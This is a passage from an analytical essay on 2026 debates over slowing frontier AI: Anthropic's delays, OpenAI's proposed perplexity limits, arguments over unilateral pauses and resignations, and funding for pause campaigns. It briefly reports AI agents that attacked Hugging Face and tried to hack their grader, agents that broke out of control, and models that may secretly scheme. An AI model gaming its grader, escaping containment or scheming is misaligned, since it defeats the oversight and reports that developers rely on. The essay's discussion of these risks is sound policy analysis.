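Lifland's figures are highly uncertain medians, and both analyses assume the waits continue throughout the period of rapid progress. Even so, 37 days is about a tenth of the year Amodei gave as the low end of a useful delay, and 126 days is about a third. If Anthropic waits alone, a rival close behind could overtake it, so the world would gain less time.

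The delay in pre-training matters even less as a slowdown. Lifland uses his model to estimate that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate because Anthropic's other research continues. The delay seems more useful as safety work. Amodei says it let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

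Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Lifland also thinks it is good practice for a longer one. Häggström is much less forgiving, and thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whether or not its rivals do the same. Investors weren't frightened. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though share prices move for many reasons.

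### Slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced these measures, Amodei says that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first, he values the benefits, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the terms of the 2023 essay, he thinks the world is in the middle scenario, where alignment is hard but achievable. The promise to stop binds only Anthropic, but it is also the company's vaguest promise, because he doesn't say what evidence would lead it to stop.

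His alternative is the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic succeeds commercially while showing that careful practices are possible, so that rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

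Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting trick, although he suspects some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. His main objection is that Anthropic makes others run two races, one to superintelligence and one to a standard of safety he considers woefully inadequate. Amodei says his company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

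Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and resume only if negotiations fail. Amodei mentions international coordination only briefly in the second essay, though it was one of his three steps in September.

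The laws Amodei now supports would be stricter than anything his company has promised. They would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period, and would let governments block releases and internal training. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, as he did when Congress considered one in 2025, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. Amodei also backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills to address the worry that China would catch up.

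Asking for these measures goes against a company's commercial interests, which counts in Amodei's favour. The measures also depend on governments, and he knows how slow governments are. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal depends on rivals accepting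 both the limits and the way of measuring them.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. The calculation uses the probability the model assigned to each word that came next in a passage. If those probabilities average one in four (using the geometric mean), the perplexity is 4. A better model gives the right words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. The companies could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown that they could do so safely. Anyone with access to the model and an agreed text could check its perplexity.

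Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing working code. This training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the limit could still do more of it.

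Kaplan's last objection is the most serious. A perplexity limit could slow the safer part of training and encourage the riskier part, in which a system learns from rewards. Such a system can learn to get rewards by cheating, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hack the program that graded them. A limit on several measures at once, or on the computing power companies use for AI research, might be harder to evade. Lifland prefers a limit on computing power.

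### What the companies kept doing

Neither company stopped releasing models that autumn. Anthropic launched a new version of its public model in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), and Mowshowitz reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 the same month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. But by November 30, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one of them.

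Six days earlier, Axios had reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) describes these models as far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" could mean dozens of people or thousands, but their fears conflict with their own financial interests.

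OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. Anthropic is right, so pausing releases is a poor substitute for pausing development. Customers can't misuse a model they don't have, but the company's researchers can still use it to build the next one, which is the process Amodei says he wants to slow. Anthropic's waiting period restricts that use for every new frontier model, but only for the first two weeks.

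## Should a safety-minded company or employee stop alone?

A company that thinks superintelligence is dangerous could stop developing it without waiting for its rivals or a treaty, and so could any of its employees. Some people who want to stop the race ask them to do that. People preparing for the race to continue would rather the careful company keep its lead and its most worried staff. Someone who supports both strategies still has to choose between them here, because a company can't stop for good and also keep its lead.

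### What Alexander objects to

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA*, published on 31 October 2026, set off an argument about this that was still going in December. Alexander attributes three claims to SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"):

- Companies that take alignment seriously have a moral duty to stop on their own, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees of those companies who take alignment seriously should quit, whether they work on capabilities or on alignment, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.
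- Countries that take alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own, even if they expect others to keep racing. His example is a future United States that does this while China carries on.

He adds that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. He would also like a global pause, but if there isn't one, he wants careful companies to be able to use their lead time for safety work. If they stop for good, they will lose that lead. If their worried employees leave, the alignment teams get worse and fewer people are left to insist on using the lead for safety. He thinks stopping or quitting would raise the chance of a global pause infinitesimally, if at all.

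As Mowshowitz summarises the post, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only if you accept some combination of four claims: alignment is close to hopeless, at least in a race; racing under these conditions is wrong in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations raise awareness and help to win a pause. Alexander also thinks SURA is bad even for the chances of a global pause. Mowshowitz replies that the list is incomplete, so SURA could be a good idea even if all four claims were false.

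Mowshowitz mainly disagrees about the trade-off. He accepts that many actions that help win a global pause could, in general, hurt the fallback. But he says most of the particular actions people complain about help with both, though not equally. He also distinguishes between everyone following SURA and a few more people following it. If every careful company shut down, the fallback would fail. He is unsure what a bit more pressure to stop would do, but expects reasonable versions of it to help even the fallback.

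That could happen, for example, if a company gave its alignment team more computing power because it feared losing more staff. The size of the loss also depends on how many people leave. Suppose a company's 100 alignment researchers face the diminishing returns used earlier and together improve the odds by ten percentage points. If they all leave, the company loses those ten points, but if only one leaves, it loses a twentieth of a point, which is half the average contribution per researcher.

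Alexander could fairly answer that nobody controls how many people take public advice. But very few people give up a well-paid job because of a blog post, so it seems more realistic to judge the advice by what a few resignations would do.

Mowshowitz accepts that the world as a whole should work for a pause while preparing for a race, but he doesn't think this means every person or group has to do both.

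### Should a company save its pause for later?

Nicholas Decker supported Alexander two days after *Against SURA*, in the post sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize. Decker thinks a pause now would waste the careful companies' lead, because he doesn't expect AI to be able to kill everyone within three years. He compares it to OpenAI's decision in 2019 not to release its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. He now finds that decision rather silly, and he expects people to look back on a pause at today's models the same way.

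This would be a good reason to wait if everyone knew when the danger would arrive. Forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 have to worry just as much about pausing too late. A company that has never paused may also find it hard to do so during a crisis.

Decker also argues that nobody will ever know that they have solved alignment. Developers can't prove that an AI isn't secretly scheming, and any AI they use to check it might be scheming too. So he thinks a call for a pause is really a call to stop forever. He borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a visitor to an island hears people say "gavagai" whenever they see a rabbit. The visitor can't prove that the word means "rabbit", but people communicate without such proof, and Decker thinks they will have to do without it for alignment too.

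He is right that a pause until somebody has proof of safety might never end. But most regulators approve medicines and aircraft without proof that nothing can go wrong, and a pause could end on evidence similar to what they accept. It could also end on a fixed date.

### A pause that ends if nobody joins

People who argue about pausing often have different pauses in mind. Alexander made fun of this in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A supporter proposes that America and China both stop training new AIs while still running existing ones, and the opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead during a unilateral pause.

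Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander, too, is now arguing against a weak version of the opposing view. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving describes a better version, in which a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped capability research. It might stop only its large training runs, or small experiments as well. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. Irving says Alexander admits, deep in his post, that he is arguing against a cruder kind of pause.

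The company would also define the pause itself. It could base the definition on its existing teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on one with competitors. It could then work with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition and adapt it to their work.

Irving's plan differs from a promise to stop once everyone else does, because one company goes first and accepts a limited loss. Two companies that sincerely made that promise could wait for each other forever. Katja Grace's arms-race game shows why going first could work. With her 50% chance of catastrophe, a player whose rival holds back gets 0 by holding back too and −1 by building, so a company that visibly pauses gives its rival a reason to pause too. But a rival who puts the risk below 45% will build regardless of what anyone else does, and the leaders of AI companies disagree about the risk.

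Irving doubts that a company would always agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an unconditional one, even though it risks less, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing. For example, if one rival delayed a training run and another said it was "reviewing its plans", the company would have to decide whether either had joined the pause. It could avoid some of this ambiguity by saying in advance what would count as joining, such as two named rivals letting an outside evaluator confirm that they have stopped their largest runs.

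Rivals would have the same trouble judging the first company. After Anthropic announced its six-week delay in pre-training, a commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had finished a round of pre-training and was due to spend time on the later stages anyway. Another commenter thought somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause. Whistleblowing offers some protection, but a company that writes its own definition of a pause can do a lot without technically breaking it.

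### When would a two-month pause be worth it?

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for two months. If the rival pauses too, both stay paused for longer. If it doesn't, the company resumes with a four-month lead.

The values here are invented. Without a pause, the chance of a good outcome is 30%. Each month of lead is worth two percentage points, so a pause that nobody joins lowers the chance to 26%. A joint pause raises it to 50%. If p is the probability that the rival follows, then the chance of a good outcome with the pause, in per cent, is

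50p + 26(1 − p) = 26 + 24p.

The pause breaks even when this equals 30, so p = 4/24, or about 17%. In general, the break-even probability is the loss if nobody follows, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain if others do, which here is 4/(4 + 20).

If the company stops for good and nobody follows, it loses the value of all six months, or 12 points. The break-even probability is then 12/(12 + 20), or about 38%. Being able to start again therefore more than halves the chance of success the company needs. But if the true chance is only 1%, even the two-month pause is a mistake, since it lowers the chance of a good outcome from 30% to about 26%. This is roughly Alexander's view.

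The answer also depends on how well you think a race would go. To explain why Anthropic won't stop alone, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post imagined somebody who thinks things have an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic builds quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. This optimist might also think that a joint pause would raise the chance to 90%, and that pausing alone for two months would lose a third of Anthropic's 20-point advantage. A pessimist might give the race a 5% chance of ending well, expect a joint pause to raise that to 25%, and think each month of lead adds half a point.

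| | Pessimist | Middle case | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome with no pause | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Good outcome if the rival follows | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Two-month pause, nobody follows | 4% | 26% | about 73% |
| **Break-even for the two-month pause** | 5% | 17% | 40% |
| Permanent stop, nobody follows | 2% | 18% | 60% |
| **Break-even for the permanent stop** | 13% | 38% | 67% |

Suppose all three think there is a 20% chance that the rival would follow, whether they paused for two months or stopped permanently. The two-month pause is then always better than the permanent stop, so all three would choose between that pause and no pause. The pessimist and the person in the middle would try the pause, and the optimist wouldn't. The pessimist would even prefer a permanent stop to no pause. All three agree about the rival and disagree about alignment, so arguing about game theory would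 waste their time.

Some details make the pause look better. If the staff who move to alignment win back one point in two months, the middle case breaks even at 3/23, or 13%. A leader that stops also gives its followers less to copy. If that slows the rival to three quarters of its usual speed for those two months, the company loses only a month and a half of its lead, which wins back another point and lowers the break-even to 9%.

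Stopping alone looks worse when the company's lead is short. CA23 puts Anthropic's expected lead at under a month, and a company one month ahead that paused for two months would restart a month behind. If losing first place subtracts ten points, the break-even rises to 33%. The calculation also has to leave out rivals who would have stopped anyway, since the pause wouldn't have caused them to stop.

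A pause that no other company joins might still help by persuading governments that the danger is real. If a lasting global halt has an 80% chance of ending well, as in the earlier model, the pause would have to raise the chance of such a halt by about seven percentage points to do as much good as harm. That seems like a lot to expect from a two-month pause at one company.

### Would rivals follow?

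Recent events don't clearly show whether rivals would follow a company that stopped alone. In September, Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and by that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had objected two days earlier. But the leaders who agreed were endorsing a slowdown that would bind everyone, and they gave up nothing by agreeing. When OpenAI paused its training in July after its agents broke out, the race went on.

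The commenter who supplied the optimist's figures thought OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it this autumn about as much as the delay had slowed Anthropic. If so, Anthropic has lost little ground to OpenAI. But this was luck rather than coordination, and OpenAI could speed up again without breaking any promise.

The distances matter too. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than a year. A six-month lead is therefore generous for a single company but fairly realistic for the American companies together. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that they could slow down for a month or so without losing the lead to China, so that a slowdown could start with just Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. StanislavKrym replied with a useful comparison. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released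 on 23 October, had a score on one index of capabilities that an OpenAI model first exceeded on 23 April. If the gap is six months, a month's joint pause would leave five. (Chinese companies could close some of the gap by stealing a model, with or without a pause.)

Similar reasoning applies to Alexander's third plank, about countries. Lifland's proposal to pause AI research while negotiating with China is Irving's plan on a national scale. If the talks failed, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and would try to slow China down. This isn't SURA as Alexander defines it, because it includes a plan in case the talks fail. It would probably work better than a pause at one company, since a government can stop all its companies at once, leaving no domestic rival to take advantage. China might still prefer to wait and see how long America could keep up the pause.

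### Could everyone follow the same rule?

Vitalik Buterin objects to the fallback on moral grounds. He starts from a principle, learned partly from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, that one should treat people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. The principle builds on the Golden Rule and on Kant. In one of those essays, Alexander also distinguished symmetric weapons such as violence, which work as well for bad people as for good ones, from asymmetric weapons such as logical argument, which work better for whoever is right.

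Racing to build superintelligence first is a symmetric weapon, because any company or country can decide that it is the responsible one and must hurry. If they all do, they create the race. Buterin points out that in many conflicts both sides have good reason to think they are right, and that forcing your own idea of justice on everyone else then starts to look selfish. He thinks AI intellectuals in the San Francisco Bay Area have come to think in terms of a small coalition rather than a large one. He says he has only medium confidence in all this.

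The difficulty with this kind of test is that the result depends on how you describe the rule. "Hurry if you are the good guys" fails badly, but Alexander's rule is closer to "try for a pause with everyone, and stay ahead only if that fails". If everyone followed that rule and trusted the others to follow it, they would all pause. But they could also all follow it and still race, if each decided that the others would never stop.

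The rule "stop no matter what the others do" works if every company follows it, but if only the careful companies do, the careless ones win the race. Irving's rule works better because the companies would all pause if they all adopted it, and a company that adopted it alone would lose only a couple of months.

Alexander answered Buterin on Twitter, in a reply that Pace quotes. He says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But if you try your hardest to strike a bargain and fail, he doesn't think you should then press the better side to surrender. He offers four comparisons, none of which he considers perfect:

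- *Elections.* He thinks both big American parties lie constantly, but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. SURA would be like telling good citizens to stop voting for them, or telling Democratic candidates to drop out halfway so that the Republicans win.
- *War.* Countries should do everything they can to avoid it. But he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, good people to desert its army, or good arms manufacturers to stop supplying it.
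- *Nuclear arms.* He would like everyone to disarm by treaty, but doesn't think any country should give up all its weapons while its enemies keep theirs.
- *Twitter.* He hates it and wishes nobody used it. He stays because bad people would dominate the discussion if the good ones left.

Pace replied on 3 December with comparisons of his own. In one, the government of Mexico discovers that some drug cartels are arming to overthrow it. A group of citizens is arming to overthrow the government first, and promises to then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

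In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone on Earth. One country is secretly building enough of them to threaten you with extinction and take power. A third country finds out and races to build its own first, so that it can take power from you and then deal with the other. Pace also imagines a social network so addictive that users are dying, and an equally deadly rival whose founders plan to make it safe once everybody has joined.

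The two sets of comparisons differ in what happens if the better side wins. In Alexander's, Ukrainians are much better off if Ukraine wins, and the Democrats taking office doesn't carry a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. In Pace's, nuclear weapons are deadly whoever fires them, and the better social network still kills its users. Alexander's comparisons fit if a careful company is much more likely than a careless one to build a safe superintelligence, while Pace's fit better if all the companies are about equally likely to fail. This is the same disagreement about alignment that separated the optimist from the pessimist.

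Alexander's nuclear example has two further weaknesses. A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades as a deterrent without using them, but a company in his fallback builds superintelligence to release it. Ukraine was invaded, whereas the AI companies chose to compete, and each makes the others hurry.

Pace's examples also rest on a convenient assumption, that you run a government able to arrest both militias. Such a government should of course arrest both. But a single researcher or company can't arrest anyone, and Alexander is asking what to do when nobody else will stop the worse side. That would be a good argument for helping the citizens' militia only if the government really were powerless, and people who tell governments they are powerless may help make that true.

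### Should employees leave?

In Pace's last comparison, a person works on AI safety at one company while another company builds a doomsday device. The person's company then decides to build one too, because it considers its people more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Should the person stay, or quit and condemn both companies?

An employee's decision differs from the company's. A company can pause for two months and start again, but an employee who resigns in protest probably won't get the job back. One departure also hardly affects the company's lead, so the decision depends more on who would take over the work, what the employee could change from inside, and whether anyone would listen to the warning.

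A company can replace a researcher who quits, which weakens both the case for quitting a job that makes models more capable and the case for staying in one that makes them safer. Suppose the company takes three months to find a replacement, who is 80% as good. Over the first year the replacement does 0.8 × 9/12, or 60%, of the work the researcher would have done, so quitting reduces that year's work by only 40% in either job.

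SURA's second plank asks both capabilities and alignment researchers to quit. A capabilities researcher who leaves slows the race slightly, as long as they don't join a rival. An alignment researcher's resignation helps only if it does more good as a warning than their research would have done. Some work is hard to classify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably is useful for safety and also makes the model easier to sell.

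If people who are worried about AI risk refuse a job at an AI company, the company will tend to fill it with someone less worried. A company with plenty of good applicants also loses very little when one of them refuses, and it will lose even less as AI does more of the research.

The main reason to worry about asking the people who take the danger most seriously to resign is that they would lose their influence inside the company. Suppose six of a company's ten senior researchers want to delay a training run and four don't. If three of the six resign in protest and nobody replaces them in time, the vote goes four to three in favour of training.

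This argument assumes, though, that the company decides by something like a vote. An employee who has spent three years objecting to things that happened anyway should conclude that they have less influence than they hoped. They may also have changed more than the company has, because people absorb the views of those around them. To check their influence, they could list the last few decisions they changed. If they can't name any, they can't give influence as a reason to stay, though they may have other reasons.

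A threat to resign can also influence a company, but only if managers believe it. Ten employees who say they will leave together if the company drops a particular safeguard are harder to ignore than one, and if the threat works, none of them has to leave.

Mowshowitz says in his reply that quitting a major lab while raising alarms "obviously works". The best recent example is Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his resignation statement, he accused both companies of racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (reproduced in Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). Perrigo (2026) writes in *The AI Tipping Point* that the statement drew public attention to AI safety. Amodei published his call for a slower pace within days.

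The timing makes the resignation look more influential than it may have been. Amodei gave the speed of recent progress and the Hugging Face hack as his reasons, not Coxon's resignation. Concern was also already growing. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) recounts that hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Resignations clearly can raise awareness, but it is much less clear that this one made a pause more likely.

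People had left AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, the difference this time was that key people who still worked at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. It is harder to dismiss someone who leaves as disgruntled when their former colleagues agree with them. That endorsement depended both on Coxon resigning and on other worried staff having stayed.

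Employees can speak out without resigning. Clark did so from a senior job, and Carlsmith published a long essay on restraining AI development while working at Anthropic. An employee who wants to warn people should therefore weigh resigning against what they could say if they stayed.

Ruth, who does alignment research at a leading company and hopes for a treaty, can roughly estimate whether resigning would do more good than staying. Suppose her work raises the chance that a race ends well by 0.02 percentage points a year. If she leaves and her replacement does 60% as much, that chance falls by 0.008 points. The earlier model assumed a 10% chance of a halt, and an 80% chance of a good outcome with a halt and 30% without one. Under those assumptions, her resignation offsets the loss if it raises the chance of a halt by about 0.014 points, or one in 7,000. If speaking out while keeping her job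 would have half the effect of resigning, her resignation has to raise the chance of a halt by twice as much, or about one in 3,500.

These are tiny numbers, and Ruth can't know whether she would reach them. A famous scientist who resigned might easily reach them, but a junior researcher whose statement got forty likes probably wouldn't. If either resigned quietly, they would give up their research without warning anyone.

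Some people think it is simply wrong to help build something that you think may kill everyone, however the arithmetic comes out. This objection is deontological because it judges an act by whether it breaks a moral rule, not only by its results. Mowshowitz isn't a deontologist, but he agrees that building such a thing seems "rather deontologically" evil. He thinks the obvious thing to do is stop, and that anyone who carries on needs a very good reason.

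The usual reason for continuing is that somebody else would build it anyway, and build it worse. The claim that somebody else would do it excuses too much by itself, since a hired killer could say the same. A better argument is that taking part makes the disaster less likely. For example, an engineer might think that a dam her firm is planning has a 20% chance of bursting and drowning the town below, while a rival firm's dam would have a 40% chance. (These are the optimist's figures for AI, turned round.) If the town will get a dam either way, choosing her firm's halves the risk, but many people would still say that she mustn't build it.

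I think it bothers them partly because nobody has asked the town. If the engineer quietly builds the safer dam, she makes a decision that belonged to the people who live there. They might decide not to have a dam at all if she told them about the 20%. Both sides of the SURA debate should at least be able to agree that she should warn them, because the warning is useful whether she keeps her job or leaves it.

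A rule against imposing any risk on strangers would forbid most engineering, so the rule needs a threshold. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of things going very badly must be above it, since no one would license a bridge with a 25% chance of collapsing. The rule is harder to apply to people who work only on reducing the danger, such as someone who tests models for deception and can delay their release. They are more like a dam's safety inspector, though an inspector whose reports the firm always ignores mostly helps it look responsible.

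Decker worries that if refusing to work for an AI company becomes a condition of being a decent person, the companies will take warnings about danger as a ploy by people who would oppose AI regardless. He compares this to people who denied climate change because they feared that conceding anything would bring on the worst possible solutions. He has a point about persuasion, since a researcher who is wondering whether to sign a petition or delay a training run is more likely to listen to someone who doesn't begin by calling them evil. But whether a warning puts people off doesn't affect whether it is true, and an employee who has come to believe that the work is wrong can't very well stay just to keep the conversation friendly.

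## How are people and money divided between the strategies?

An employee who leaves an AI company to work for a treaty has few organizations to join. In 2025, the four best-known groups that want a halt (PauseAI, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI) had the equivalent of about 45 full-time campaign staff in total, going by the figures in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The same report counted about 600 people doing technical safety research.

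*Plan 1 and Plan 2* bases its case for funding campaigns on a similar imbalance in money. It is fairly easy to check this imbalance but harder to tell whether it makes campaigning a better investment.

### Who gives and who gets

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. The figures below come from the 2026 *AI safety funder bulletin*, which says that many of them are best guesses from public information.

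| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
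| Six smaller funders | About $30 million | At least $50 million |

These figures add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting because funders give to each other. The Coefficient figure may be too high. Justen, whose employer gets money from Coefficient, says Coefficient has moved more than $530 million to AI risk since 2016. Either most of that came in a single year or the bulletin counts grants that Justen leaves out. The second seems likely, because the bulletin includes a Coefficient fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

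The groups that want a halt spend much less. The largest is the Future of Life Institute, which the bulletin omits. According to its *Financial Statements* for 2025, it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $17.6 million on its own programmes. MIRI expected to spend $6.5–7 million that year.

In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour appeal for funds for ControlAI but don't give its current budget. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025 and reports about 200 million views of its material. Those views would cost at most $1.8 million at $9 per thousand, which the appeal uses as a typical price. If each employee costs $150,000, staff and views together would cost about $4 million.

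PauseAI is much smaller. Its undated funding plan says that almost all its workers are volunteers and that it has about €90,000 in the bank. Joseph Miller put the cost of its British branch at around £100,000 a year, and the branch had no funding beyond June 2026.

These groups spent about $29 million in 2025, excluding the Future of Life Institute's grants, some of which may pay for research. That is roughly 5% of all the money above, or about 9% with the grants included. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a technical safety nonprofit, has a single grant of $36 million from Coefficient. FAR.AI, another technical nonprofit, announced over $30 million in new funding, which it will use to roughly double its team of 15 researchers (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*).

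So *Plan 1 and Plan 2* is right that the imbalance is large. The campaigners' money is also precarious, because the Future of Life Institute accounts for about three fifths of the $29 million and gets 99% of its revenue from one donor.

The imbalance may be growing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the only funder in the bulletin whose listed priorities include restricting AI, through measures such as speed limits, off-switches and committees that could veto projects. Its share of the total falls from about 6% in 2025 to under 2% in 2026. However, MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a $10 million gift from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor. The gift is small compared with Coefficient's budget, but it would pay for more than a year of MIRI's work.

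### Money that serves neither strategy

Not all of the other 90% or more goes to making AI safe during a race. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and Macroscopic funds work on the welfare of AI systems. Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $3.0 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in February 2025 and $5.4 million to an AI governance programme at Oxford. Research like this might help a government negotiate a treaty or regulate companies that carry on racing, or it might do neither.

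The staffing figures have the same problem. About 500 people worked on AI safety outside technical research in 2025, but only about a tenth of them worked for groups that want a halt or, like the AI Futures Project, a long slowdown. Most of the others worked in government bodies, universities and policy institutes, including about 50 at the European AI Office. Some technical work is hard to classify too, since a test for dangerous abilities could be as useful to a treaty inspector as to a company racing to develop AI.

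Political spending also belongs mostly in this middle group. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) covers the rise in this spending before the American midterm elections, and *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes AI safety political action committees as major funders. These committees want more regulation, but that could mean anything from a reporting rule to a strict licence, so donating to them may not help bring about a treaty.

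*Plan 1 and Plan 2* doesn't count general AI policy as an effort to stop the race, which seems right, but policy work shouldn't then count as making AI safe during a race either. The fairest comparison is between campaigns for a halt and technical research, which has about 13 times as many people.

### Where people work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* updates a 2022 count of about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. In three years, the technical group doubled and the non-technical group grew fivefold. The non-technical growth includes a lot of policy work and rather few campaigners.

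The count gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. These figures were guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and they included only teams that work on safety full time. Readers thought they were low, and one put DeepMind's team at more than 40. Another noticed that the estimates for past years had also risen, and suggested that the current ones might be too low by 50–100%. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

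The count puts campaigners at about 4% of the field, but the true share of paid campaigners is more likely to be below that than above it. The count probably missed a larger proportion of people in companies, which don't list every researcher, than in campaign groups with a public staff page. Its figure of 20 full-time workers at PauseAI may also be too high, since most of the group's people are volunteers.

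Training programmes mostly prepare people for research. MATS, one of the best known, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Perhaps 2,000–2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the field in 2025. If the four campaign groups doubled in size and hired only from these programmes, they would take about one graduate in 50. The rest would have to find jobs in research or policy, or leave the field.

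Policy training can lead to jobs in companies or government. GovAI lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went in 2025. A Senate adviser could work on a treaty, and so could someone on a company's policy team, though probably with less freedom.

Campaigning doesn't seem to require a fellowship. ControlAI's only employee in Canada had no policy experience, yet briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year and helped bring about parliamentary hearings on AI risk. ControlAI gives its staff simple targets, such as the number of lawmakers who publicly support its campaign, so a new graduate can tell whether an approach is working. A fellowship graduate who wants to stop the race may have spent a year learning skills that campaigning hardly uses.

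### What researchers believe

Ruth, the company researcher who hopes for a treaty, would count here as someone working on safety during a race. People's jobs are a poor guide to their opinions, and the evidence about opinions is much weaker than the evidence about jobs.

The most detailed interviews are in *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI published in 2024, but they are now dated. The interviewer talked to 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven of them found a takeover by misaligned AI plausible to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed. Their main answers to how the field might prevent a disaster were technical solutions, a stronger safety culture among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a better basic science of AI, and did not include a halt.

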